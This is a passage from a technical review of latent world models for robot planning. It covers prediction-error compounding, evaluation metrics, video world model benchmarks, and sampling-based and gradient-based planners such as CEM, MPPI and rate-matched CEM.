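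Training a model to recover the action also does not ensure that its latent states preserve objects the action does not move. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with moving and stationary dots, in which a model trained on inverse dynamics recorded the controlled dot accurately but lost the stationary one. For a robot, the lost object could be a cup it has yet to pick up. Liu and colleagues therefore add a loss for recovering the measured physical state, such as positions and velocities, from two successive latent states, which raised success to 100%, 85%, 98% and 87%. Zhu and colleagues similarly train the latent state to encode the positions of important objects. Both methods need information that ordinary video lacks, although an object detector can supply the positions. The inverse-dynamics loss needs recorded actions, which rules out most internet video. Zhang and colleagues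 tried a substitute that rewards latent states for changing over time. It stopped the predictor from ignoring actions, but the resulting plans were still no better than keeping the arm still.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

Freezing the encoder avoids the DROID problem, since training on the robot videos then cannot remove the arm from the encoder's output. Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latent states. A moving average of the encoder supplied the targets. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of DROID video, using a one-step loss and a two-step rollout loss with absolute instead of squared errors.

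Each action in V-JEPA 2-AC is seven numbers giving the total change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames, rather than a block of joined actions. The frames were supposed to be a quarter of a second apart, but Zhang and colleagues later noticed that DROID's video files specify the wrong frame rate, so each step covers about one second of real time.

Assran and colleagues ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot recordings and then on DROID. They made ten attempts per task in each laboratory, and the table gives the averages.

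| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The V-JEPA 2-AC planner looked only one step ahead. It tried 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card, or about 0.002 seconds per candidate. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, or about 0.3 seconds per candidate. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task.

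A planner with a one-step horizon could manage pick-and-place because people had divided the task for it. Besides the final goal image, it received a picture of the gripper holding the object and another of the object near its destination. It followed a fixed schedule of four steps toward the first picture, ten toward the second and four toward the final goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports that without the two extra pictures, a flat planner with the same architecture, retrained on about 130 hours of robot data, failed in all 50 attempts with the cup and all 50 with the box. It opened or closed a drawer in 30% of attempts, mostly where a straight push or pull was enough. The original success rates are therefore evidence of good short-range prediction, but little evidence that the planner can handle a task with several stages.

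The predictions were imprecise even at short range. In one reaching task, the action with the lowest predicted cost was about half as long as the correct one. Replanning made up for this, and the gripper ended within 4 cm of its goal in each of the three reaching tasks the paper plots. The model also has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point, though the robot's base is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

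### Which design choices matter

V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM differ in so many ways that comparing their scores doesn't show what makes a model good for planning. Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM's design and changed one component at a time, testing on simulated navigation, block-pushing and arm tasks and on real robot video. They kept the encoders frozen, so their results cover the predictor and the choice of encoder, but not how best to prevent collapse.

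Image encoders from the DINO family did clearly better than the V-JEPA video encoders. Terver and colleagues attribute this to DINO's sharper object boundaries. If each object occupies its own patches, moving it changes only a few of them, which is easier for a predictor to learn.

Joint readings consistently helped when they were compatible between the training and test robots. Without them, a simulated arm would come close to its goal and then oscillate, because the last small movements hardly change the image's latent state. Larger encoders and deeper predictors improved planning on DROID but not in simulators. More training data helped on almost every task. How the action enters the predictor mattered only slightly on average.

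Terver and colleagues then combined the best choices in a new model. Success rose from DINO-WM's 64% to 79% in a two-room environment, and from 66% to 70% on Push-T. On DROID, where the score measures how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones, the new model scored 48, compared with 43 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 39 for DINO-WM. Terver and colleagues had retrained V-JEPA 2-AC for this comparison after fixing an error in its rollout loss. The retrained version did slightly better than the new model on a simulated kitchen task of placing objects, at 33% to 31%, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

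These gains are modest for a search over so many components, and on the kitchen tasks even the best model failed more than two-thirds of the time. Better prediction also does not guarantee better planning. Terver and colleagues found that some models could accurately predict the results of a long sequence of actions and still fail when a planner had to choose the actions.

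## How prediction error grows with the horizon

How fast prediction error grows over a rollout depends on the size of the new error at each step and on how much the predictor amplifies earlier errors.

### The compounding bound

Suppose that the predictor's error is at most $e$ when it starts from a true latent state. Suppose also that if two latent states are some distance apart and the same action follows, the two predictions are at most $L$ times as far apart. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_k$ and the true one $z_k$ after $k$ steps. Then

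$$d_{k+1}\le\lVert P(\hat z_k,a_k)-P(z_k,a_k)\rVert+\lVert P(z_k,a_k)-z_{k+1}\rVert\le L\,d_k+e.$$

The first term is old error that the predictor passes on, and the second is new error. If the rollout starts from the true state, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e(1+L)$ after two and $e(1+L+L^2)$ after three. After $H$ steps the sum is

$$d_H\le e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $He$ when $L$ is 1. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the same short proof, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the analysis to Asadi and colleagues in 2018. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term $L^H d_0$ for an error $d_0$ in the starting state. The problem itself was familiar earlier. In 2014 Erik Talvitie trained models on their own outputs to keep rollouts stable, and in 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues used short rollouts that each began at a recorded state.

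With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.114 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.01 |

Halving the one-step error halves every number in the table. Lowering $L$ from 1.1 to 1 cuts the bound to less than half at 16 steps and to a sixth at 32. When $L$ is below 1, the bound levels off at $e/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 here.

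A model that predicts the whole distance in one jump, with an error of 0.1 whatever the distance, is ten times less accurate than the one-step model on a single step. If $L$ is 1.1, the jump has the smaller error bound for horizons of eight steps or more. If $L$ is 1, this happens from eleven steps, and if $L$ is 0.9, it never happens.

### Why the bound is often loose

The bound assumes the largest possible error at every step, always in the direction that the predictor magnifies most. Real errors partly cancel. If $L$ is 1 and errors of 0.01 point in independent random directions, they typically add up to about 0.04 after 16 steps, compared with the bound of 0.16.

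Errors also tend to stop growing once the prediction is about as wrong as a random state would be. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the error of MoSim, a one-step model with rigid-body physics built in, on a simulated cheetah. When the cheetah moved at random, the mean squared error rose from 0.05 after one step to 0.23 after 16 and 0.32 after 100, and it was still 0.32 after 200. When a trained policy made the cheetah run, the error rose from 0.28 after one step to 1.8 after 16 and 11 after 100, and by 200 steps the rollout had become numerically unstable. Whether the error levels off can therefore depend on the motion, even for the same model and body.

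The bound is useless at contacts for a different reason. A ball that just clears the edge of a doorway ends up in the next room, while a ball slightly to one side bounces back, so two almost identical states are soon far apart. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) notes that a related bound becomes vacuous at contacts and shocks because $L$ has no finite value there.

$L$ is also hard to estimate reliably. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) estimates it from a sample of states and treats a value below 1 as encouraging but not as a guarantee, since the sample may miss the worst state. The $L$ in the proof above is also a property of the learned predictor. Minimizing the one-step loss lowers $e$ but does not directly limit $L$, so training can reduce the one-step error and still make the rollout less accurate.

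### One long step against sixteen short ones

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares short-step and long-step prediction on held-out DROID clips. The short-step model makes up to 16 predictions in a row to reach up to two seconds ahead. The long-step model covers the same interval in one prediction, using a macro-action, which is a short learned code for all the actions in between. Both models use the recorded actions, and the error is the absolute difference between the predicted latent state and the latent state of the real image. The short-step model is more accurate up to about 1 second (8 short steps), and the long-step model is more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds (12 short steps).

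The two models share a frozen encoder and the same basic architecture. The short-step model was also trained with a rollout loss, so some of its training used its own predictions as input. The number of steps is therefore a likely cause of the crossover, though the two models also trained on different selections of frames. If the wrong frame rate in DROID's video files affected this test too, the real times are longer, but the order of the results does not change. The test also takes the macro-action from recorded behaviour, whereas a planner has to find a good one itself.

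The crossover point varies widely between systems. Li and colleagues built a model that compresses a sequence of actions into one code and predicts the final state directly. On a simulated one-legged hopper with random actions, the model's squared error was 35 times MoSim's after one step, about twice MoSim's after 16 and roughly equal to it after 100. On a humanoid walking under a trained policy, the direct model had a lower error than MoSim at every length they tested. After 100 steps, its error was 5.8 and MoSim's was 17.5.

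The direct model's error on the humanoid also rose from 0.28 after one step to 7.8 after 200, so the constant error in the worked example is a simplification. A long jump avoids compounding, but it is harder to learn. It also skips the states in between, so a planner cannot check whether the path goes through an obstacle.

### Three tests of accuracy

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a model is accurate enough to plan with:

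- **Prediction error** compares rollouts with recordings, using the recorded actions. It needs only held-out data.
- **Candidate ranking** checks whether the model puts different action sequences from the same start in the right order. Someone has to carry out every sequence from an identical state, which usually requires a simulator.
- **Task success** is the share of trials in which the agent reaches its goal while the planner chooses its actions.

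The bound covers only prediction error, but a planner compares candidates, so an error that affects them all equally may not change which one it picks. Suppose two candidates really end 3 and 4 units from the goal along a line. The planner still picks the better one if the model predicts 5 and 6 units, a squared error of 4 for each, but it picks the worse one if the model predicts 3.6 and 3.4, even though the squared error is then only 0.36.

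An error shared by all candidates is harmless only while it is small compared with their distance to the goal. If the goal is at 0 and two candidates are at 3 and 4, estimates that are both 4 units too low place them at -1 and 0. The candidate at 4 then appears to reach the goal exactly, even though it is the farther of the two.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, isolate the part of the error that can change a choice. Let $\hat c_k$ be the predicted cost of candidate $k$, and $c_k$ its cost when the encoder sees the real outcome. Multiplying all the predicted costs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which one is lowest. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the largest error that remains after the best such adjustment:

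$$\mathrm{DRR}=\inf_{a>0,\;b}\;\max_k\,\lvert a\hat c_k+b-c_k\rvert.$$

If the planner picks candidate $j$ but $k^*$ has the lowest true cost, the adjusted predicted cost of $j is no higher than that of $k^*$. Each adjusted cost is within the DRR of its true cost, so the true costs satisfy $c_j-c_{k^*}\le 2\,\mathrm{DRR}$.

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues froze the planner's final candidates and ran 128 of them from each start in a simulator. Different versions of a model then chose from the same list. Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it significantly improved the choices in only 7. A 23% fall in error closed half the gap between the model's choices and choices made with real outcomes for DINO-WM on Push-T, but none of it for LeWorldModel on the cube task. The extra training changed 80% of the cube choices, but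 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest were ties. On separate test starts, improvement in the choices correlated more strongly with the fall in the DRR than with the fall in prediction error (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.61).

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) tested four kinds of model on four tasks, with 300 candidates from each of 256 starts per task. Error shared by all candidates was the larger part of the total in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the error that differed between candidates gave better rankings and better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. However, in a separate test of LeWorldModel that carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

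Min and colleagues also measured how much the predictor worsens the ranking of candidates. On Push-T, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's cost and the physical error was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. On a reaching task, it was 0.46 and 0.98. For each task, they also compared the 30 best candidates by predicted outcome with the 30 best by real outcome. The two lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 candidates on average, while two random lists would share 3. This is a hard test because all the candidates came from the last round of a search and so resembled each other, but a planner has to rank such similar candidates too.

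Training on squared error can even reward a model for understating what actions do. Let $c$ be the cosine between the predicted and real differences among candidates, which is 1 when they point the same way, and let $g$ be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones. The relative error is then

$$(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2.$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the error is lowest when the model predicts differences of half the true size, so a falling loss may reflect smaller predicted effects rather than more accurate ones. The extreme case is collapse, which LeWorldModel prevents with a penalty. When Min and colleagues removed the penalty, the model's prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its success rate also fell on every task.

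Other results also indicate that average error can hide differences that matter for planning. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports that models with similar one-step errors can lead to choices that fall short of the best of 300 candidates by substantially different amounts. In an experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise affected a variable that the agent needed to identify the active goal. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes and walked into a hazard in 35, and the total prediction error did not distinguish the failures from the successes.

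### From good rankings to task success

Even a correct ranking of latent costs may not give a correct ranking on the physical task. The training method in *Two Actions from One State* (2026) improved latent rankings on all three tasks, but physical rankings improved on only two and got slightly worse on the cube task. A cost function can also lead a planner to choose poor actions when its predictions are good, as in the two-room environment. A planner may also find actions with a low predicted cost only because the model is wrong about their effects.

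Experiments on the real robot arm show that success also depends heavily on the rest of the planner. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the flat planner failed all 100 pick-and-place attempts, but it succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 80% with the box when people gave it an intermediate image of the grasp. The predictor was the same in both cases, so its errors were evidently small enough for this task, which the 0% success rate alone could not show.

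A less accurate model can be better at reaching far goals. With a limit of 50 actions, the least accurate of Singh's three models reached 54% of far goals, while the most accurate reached 20%. On near goals, the least accurate model reached 78% and the most accurate reached 94%.

Predicting the differences between actions more accurately does not reliably raise success. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives in 72 training runs. Some objectives made these predictions more accurate, most clearly on the reaching task, but tests of the planner on 1,024 episodes did not confirm a gain in success over ordinary training of the same length.

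### How long video world models stay consistent

Some world models generate video instead of latent states, which makes their errors visible. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) reviewed 200 works published up to June 2026 and compared such models with conventional simulators. It found that the models could replace simulators in some interactive uses but fell short in following physical laws and producing reproducible long rollouts. Objects can appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Only 6 of the 163 papers that described an implementation offered a way to query objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs, so a planner using any of the other models has to evaluate each predicted future from its pixels.

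Long rollouts are not necessarily accurate. *LongForcing* (2026) includes interactive rollouts of up to 24 hours, but these are qualitative stress tests. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 300 tasks that last 60 to 180 seconds and involve long series of camera movements and returns to places seen earlier. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3, whose public interface stops after 60 seconds, and Nvidia's Cosmos 3.

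| Model | Camera turns in the right direction | Match with first view on return | Physical plausibility | Coherent ongoing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World | 90 | 69 | 46 | 36 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 96 | 80 | 37 | 13 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 43 | 69 | 63 | 30 |
| Cosmos 3 | 24 | 79 | 36 | 11 |
| Genie 3 | – | – | 67 | 22 |

Eight of the 11 models with a score for following camera commands made more than 80% of turns correctly. Models do much worse on processes that should continue by themselves, such as melting or flowing. The best score is 36, and eight of the 12 models score below 20. Good control and good memory do not go together. Matrix-Game 3.0 turns correctly but often returns to a different scene, while Cosmos 3 keeps the scene but fails to make most turns. Cosmos 3 may seem to remember the scene partly because its camera hardly moves, since more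 motion was associated with less similarity on return across the benchmark.

In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent steer the camera towards goals in 10 models for up to 180 seconds. They scored the geometry, objects and richness of individual frames on a ten-point scale. Depending on the model, scores fell by 0.015 to 0.093 points per second, or about 0.9 to 5.6 points a minute. Older models often collapsed suddenly, while newer ones generally kept some usable content, although AlayaWorld, a 2026 model, declined fastest. Memory was weak throughout. After the camera briefly left a place, the models often kept its layout but lost its details, and when the camera returned from a new direction, they often produced an entirely different scene.

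These benchmarks mostly involve moving a camera through a scene. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead does not need three minutes of memory, so the benchmarks are more relevant to long plans, in which the agent must return for an object it left behind or wait for a process to finish.

### Better-looking video and task success

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models by letting agents plan with them. A policy proposes candidate plans, and the video model generates the result of each. The four tasks are recognising a partly hidden object, answering questions about a building, finding the place shown in a picture, and moving objects with a robot arm.

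The video models helped most when the agent only had to look or move around. A vision-language model recognised 50.3% of objects by itself and up to 64.8% with a video model. In navigation, success rose from 35.4% to as much as 46.5%. On the robot arm, the best success rate with a video model was 46.5%, against 44.5% without one, a difference of four trials in 200. A weaker robot policy gained far more, rising from 24.0% to 44.7%, but this was only about as good as the stronger policy without a video model.

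Visual quality did not predict success well. After further training on pairs of actions and images, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0% on object recognition, while a model with 14 billion parameters that took its instructions as text reached 58.3%. Success rose with controllability, which the benchmark measures as the similarity between predicted and real images after the same actions. This is a form of prediction error, so prediction error is useful for comparing models that differ widely in whether they follow actions at all.

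Newer measurements also show that better-looking video does not always mean a more useful model. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on robot-specific measures. For *Dream.exe* (2026), four people rated the physical plausibility of generated robot videos, and their ratings had a correlation of -0.03 with task success. LTX 2.3, whose videos were rated most plausible, ranked last in task success.

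### Ways to limit the error

Training over several steps makes the loss reflect how errors grow. In the example with $L=1.1$, a mistake in the first of 16 steps is about 4.2 times as large by the end, while a mistake in the last step is not magnified. The one-step loss weights both equally. Li and colleagues avoid this equal weighting by training on the final state of sequences up to 100 steps long. The same training also improved another model that processes actions in order, so the benefit does not depend on predicting in a single jump. However, training a step-by-step model this way takes more memory and can be unstable, because training signals must pass back through every prediction.

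*Hybrid Neural World Models* recommends training on a range of horizons, because a model trained on only one predicted worse even at that horizon. Training on a range also makes it possible to test the model's predictions by comparing one long jump with two jumps of half the length. If each jump has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ is the factor by which errors grow over half the distance, the two predictions should differ by at most $\varepsilon(2+L)$. A larger difference suggests that the state lies outside the region where the model is reliable. This test can be done without knowing the real outcome.

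Having each upper-level step cover more timesteps also helps, up to a point. On the hardest maze routes in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the success rate was 50% with 6 timesteps per step, 55% with 8, 77% with 10, 78% with 12 and 75% with 14.

Averaging the costs computed by several models can also help, because errors specific to one model partly cancel. Lu and colleagues put the costs from three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel on a common scale, averaged them and added a penalty for disagreement. This raised success on Push-T from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single copy given three times as many candidates reached 89.3%. Planning time roughly tripled, and averaging does not remove errors that all the copies share.

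The benefit of frequent replanning depends on the length of the rollouts. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners that never observe the real outcome of their actions with planners that observe it and replan after every action. Replanning raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. It cannot help much if every new plan is too short to show which way to go. The longer rollouts did better in both cases because they could reach the goal, even though their predictions had more time to drift.

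Feedback provides a similar benefit in *WorldGuide* (2026), a system that plans a task step by step and generates a video of each step. The system completed 33.3% of tasks when its planner received the generated clips, 14.7% when the planner received only the goal and its earlier actions, and 11.7% when the planner fixed the whole plan at the start.

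## Searching for a good action sequence

Even with an accurate predictor and a sensible cost function, a planner has to find actions that lower the cost. It can evaluate a plan only by running a rollout. Most planners for latent world models sample candidate action sequences using the cross-entropy method (CEM) or model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Others compute the gradient of the cost with respect to each action and adjust the actions to reduce the cost.

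A small problem is enough to compare them. A ball at 0 must reach 3 in two moves, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the cost is $(a_1+a_2-3)^2$. Any two moves that add up to 3 are perfect. Suppose a sampling planner draws these six candidates first:

| Candidate | Ball ends at | Cost | Weight in MPPI (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9) | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.591 |
| (1.5, 0.4) | 1.9 | 1.21 | 0.396 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 | 5.29 | 0.007 |
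| (-0.4, 1.1) | 0.7 | 5.29 | 0.007 |
| (0.1, -0.8) | -0.7 | 13.69 | under 0.001 |
| (-1.0, -0.3) | -1.3 | 18.49 | under 0.001 |

### The cross-entropy method

CEM gives each number in the plan its own normal distribution. In each round, it draws candidate plans from these distributions, runs a rollout for each and keeps the few with the lowest costs, called the elites. It then sets each distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the elites for the next round.

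With two elites, the mean in the example moves to (1.35, 0.65), which takes the ball to 2. The elites happen to be similar, so the spreads shrink to 0.15 and 0.25. A candidate that reaches 3 is now about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, so only about one draw in 3,300 gets that far. Later rounds still move the mean towards 3, but they usually narrow the spreads too, so the search may converge too early.

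With 30 elites instead of two, the elites are rarely this similar by chance. The spreads also depend on the update rule. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of elites, which would give spreads of 0.21 and 0.35 here. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) moves its means and spreads only halfway to the new values. If the example had started with means of 0 and spreads of 1, the halfway update would leave spreads of about 0.58 and 0.63, and about one draw in 110 would reach 3.

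The CEM planners released with DINO-WM and similar models execute the final mean, not the best candidate. Averaging removes random jitter, but if some elites pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average runs into it. Some planners add the current mean to the next round's candidates, so that they at least compute a predicted cost for the mean itself.

### Model predictive path integral control

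MPPI uses all the candidates and weights them by cost. If candidate $i$ has cost $c_i$, the new mean is

$$\mu=\sum_i w_i\,a^{(i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-c_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j/\lambda}}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the planner favours low-cost candidates. With $\lambda=1$ the mean becomes about (1.30, 0.70), almost the same as with CEM. With $\lambda=0.1$ it is (1.21, 0.89), close to the single best candidate. With $\lambda=10$ the high-cost candidates get much more weight, and the mean of (0.70, 0.50) moves the ball only to 1.2. A good temperature depends on the scale of the cost, because multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. CEM uses only the order of the costs, so rescaling them does not affect it.

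The version of MPPI that *Skill-JEPA* (2026) describes keeps its spread fixed. With a spread of 1 for each move, about 24% of the next candidates would reach 3 or more, so the search would not get stuck at 2, but it never concentrates its candidates around a good plan. *Skill-JEPA* also includes predictive sampling, which draws candidates in a single round and takes the best-scoring one. That round has 9,000 candidates, so that all the methods use the same number of rollouts.

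### Gradient descent through the predictor

A planner can also start from one plan and improve it by gradient descent. In the example, the slope of the cost with respect to each move is $2(a_1+a_2-3)$. From (0, 0) the slope is -6 for both moves, and with a step size of 0.1 the plan becomes (0.6, 0.6) and then (0.96, 0.96). Each step closes 40% of the remaining distance to the goal, so after ten steps the ball ends within 0.02 of it. If the step size is above 0.5, each step overshoots the goal by more than the last.

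With a learned predictor, the planner gets the slopes by working backwards through the rollout. For the first action, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_0}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat z_H}\,\frac{\partial \hat z_H}{\partial \hat z_{H-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \hat z_2}{\partial \hat z_1}\,\frac{\partial \hat z_1}{\partial a_0}.$$

Each step of gradient descent needs only one rollout and one backward pass, while a CEM round needs hundreds of rollouts. But the slope for each action includes a factor for every later step, and these factors multiply. If each factor is 2 in a ten-step plan, the slope for the first action includes a factor of 512 that the slope for the last action lacks, which makes it hard to find a step size that suits both. Gradient descent also follows only the local slope. If a robot's gripper is 5 cm from a block, moving it slightly does not move the block,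 so the slope does not reflect the benefit of a push. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) notes that engineers often prefer sampling for navigation and contact-rich manipulation because it performs better there.

### What a plan costs

The introduction's CEM setting of 30 rounds and 9,000 rollouts per plan is common. In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) used LeWorldModel with 300 candidates per round to measure how much the later rounds add. The times cover all the planning for a batch of eight episodes, with at most two plans per episode.

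| Task | Rounds | Successes out of 32 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Push-T | 15 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Push-T | 30 | 29 | 6.6 |
| Moving a cube | 5 | 25 | 2.2 |
| Moving a cube | 30 | 25 | 7.3 |

On Push-T, stopping after five rounds halves the number of successes, but rounds 16 to 30 only add time. On the cube task, running 30 rounds instead of five brings no net gain, although each setting solved three episodes that the other failed. Huang then trained a rule that checks after five rounds whether the elites' first actions still differ and whether costs are still falling. In new Push-T trials, the rule used 24% fewer candidates than always running 15 rounds, but successes fell from 28 to 25 out of 32.

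Planning with larger models takes much longer. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) timed DINO-WM on Push-T with one A100 graphics card. A plan took from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM, depending on the number of rollouts, and from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradient descent.

### Warm starts and smoother candidates

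Running 9,000 rollouts for every plan takes too long for a robot that replans frequently. A warm start reduces the work by beginning the search from the unused part of the last plan. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, the planner removes the block it has just carried out, moves the rest of the plan forward, fills the gap at the end with zeros and runs only three CEM rounds. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* combines a warm start with three rounds of 96 candidates, for a total of 288 rollouts.

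Sampling random actions that vary smoothly over time also helps. If a ball makes 25 independent random moves with a spread of 1, the moves mostly cancel, and its final position has a spread of 5. If it repeats one random move 25 times, the spread is 25. With independent noise, therefore, few candidates move far from the start.

Time-correlated noise, or coloured noise, lies between these extremes. The planner splits a random sequence into oscillations and scales each one by $f^{-\beta/2}$, where $f$ is its frequency. With $\beta=0$ the noise stays independent, and larger values favour slow changes. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses $\beta=2$. Its planner also passes the five best sequences from each round straight into the next, but does not use a warm start.

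*Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) introduced the improved cross-entropy method (iCEM), which combines coloured noise with elites that carry over between rounds and between plans. In tests that removed or added one feature at a time, coloured noise consistently had a very large effect, and the features mattered most when rollouts were scarce. With 45 rollouts per step, the full method could make a simulated humanoid stand up and a simulated hand open a door.

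### Search error and model error

When a planner fails, a better search might have succeeded with the same model, or the model and its cost might have made the failure unavoidable. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, found a way to put bounds on the two shares. They fix the model, the cost and the number of rollouts, and consider every planner that relies only on the costs, or cost gradients, that the model gives its candidates. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any such planner could achieve. Search error is the rest of the actual planner's failure rate. For a planner $P_0$ with failure rate $F(P_0)$,

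$$F(P_0)=E_{\text{model}}+E_{\text{search}}.$$

Nobody can test every possible planner, but a single better planner $P_1$ gives a bound on each part:

$$E_{\text{model}}\le F(P_1),\qquad E_{\text{search}}\ge F(P_0)-F(P_1).$$

If the old planner fails in 10% of episodes and the new one in 6%, search error caused the old planner to fail in at least 4% of episodes. This holds only if the new planner does not use a simulator, a trained policy or a second model, because these would add knowledge that the world model lacks. Model error here includes failures caused by a bad cost function. Search error includes failures from plans that look good only because the model is wrong, if another planner could have avoided those plans.

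To find a better planner, Yin and colleagues looked at how the models take in actions. DINO-WM reads five actions per step, but its released planner draws each of the five independently. Let $\bar a$ be the average of one coordinate over a block. Then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}a_j^2=5\bar a^2+\sum_{j=1}^{5}(a_j-\bar a)^2.$$

If the draws are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the left side is 5 on average. The average of five draws has variance 1/5, so on average the first term on the right is 1 and the second is 4. Only a fifth of the exploration changes the block's average, and the rest is jitter within the block. Refitting the distributions does not change this share, because the next round again draws the five actions independently.

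In the Push-T recordings used in training, by contrast, neighbouring actions have a correlation of 0.87, and block averages account for 79% of the variance. These averages have a spread of 0.89, but the released planner draws an average at least that large only 4.7% of the time in its first round. The jitter within each block also seems to matter little to the result. When Yin and colleagues replaced every block of actions in 21 held-out recordings with its average, the agent still reached the states recorded 25, 50 and 75 actions later in all 21.

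Their planner, rate-matched CEM, draws one action per block and repeats it five times, so a Push-T plan has 10 numbers instead of 50. The model, cost function and number of rollouts stay the same. They tested it on DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs. DDP-WM has the same encoder and training data as DINO-WM but a different predictor, and JEPA-WMs is the model family that Terver and colleagues released. The tasks were Push-T, Wall (two rooms with a door) and PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze). The table gives failures with the released planner and then with rate-matched CEM.

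| Model | Episodes per task | Push-T | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 150 | 12 → 8 | 13 → 2 | 3 → 0 |
| DDP-WM | 150 | 19 → 14 | 11 → 2 | 6 → 2 |
| JEPA-WMs | 96 | 34 → 21 | 24 → 9 | 13 → 3 |

With the new planner, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so search error caused at least an estimated 55% of the original failures. At 95% confidence, the lower bound is 38%. Ranking models by their success rates is therefore risky. With the released planner, DINO-WM failed 28 times and DDP-WM 36 times, a difference that could be due to chance, and each model failed 18 fewer times with the new planner.

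The effect was weaker on Push-T, where failures fell by 34%, compared with 74% on the two navigation tasks. Push-T requires both the block and the pusher to end in the right place. With JEPA-WMs, the better search reduced failures from 34 to 21. Failures where only the pusher was out of place fell from 18 to 5, while those where the block was out of place stayed at 16.

### Why one decision per block helps

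Rate-matched CEM changes several things at once, which Yin and colleagues tested separately. Repeating actions is not essential, since interpolating smoothly between decisions gave DDP-WM a 91.3% success rate on Push-T, compared with 90.7% with repeated actions and 87.3% with the released planner. The final search does not need to be small either. Searching by block for 15 rounds and then freeing every action for another 15 also gave 91.3%.

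The scale of the block averages matters more. When rate-matched CEM started with a spread of 0.45, matching the released planner's block averages, its advantage disappeared on all three tasks. Widening the released planner's spread until its block averages had a spread of 1 cut DDP-WM's failures from 36 to 14, compared with 18 for rate-matched CEM. But it raised JEPA-WMs' failures from 71 to 99, perhaps because it also makes the jitter within each block much larger.

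Coloured noise should have the same benefit, since it puts 86% of the exploration into the block averages. It did on PointMaze, where JEPA-WMs succeeded in 94 of 96 episodes, about as many as with rate-matched CEM. But it did worse than the released planner on Push-T (53 successes compared with 62) and Wall (66 compared with 72). The earlier evidence for coloured noise came from other tasks and smaller budgets, so its value seems to depend on the setting.

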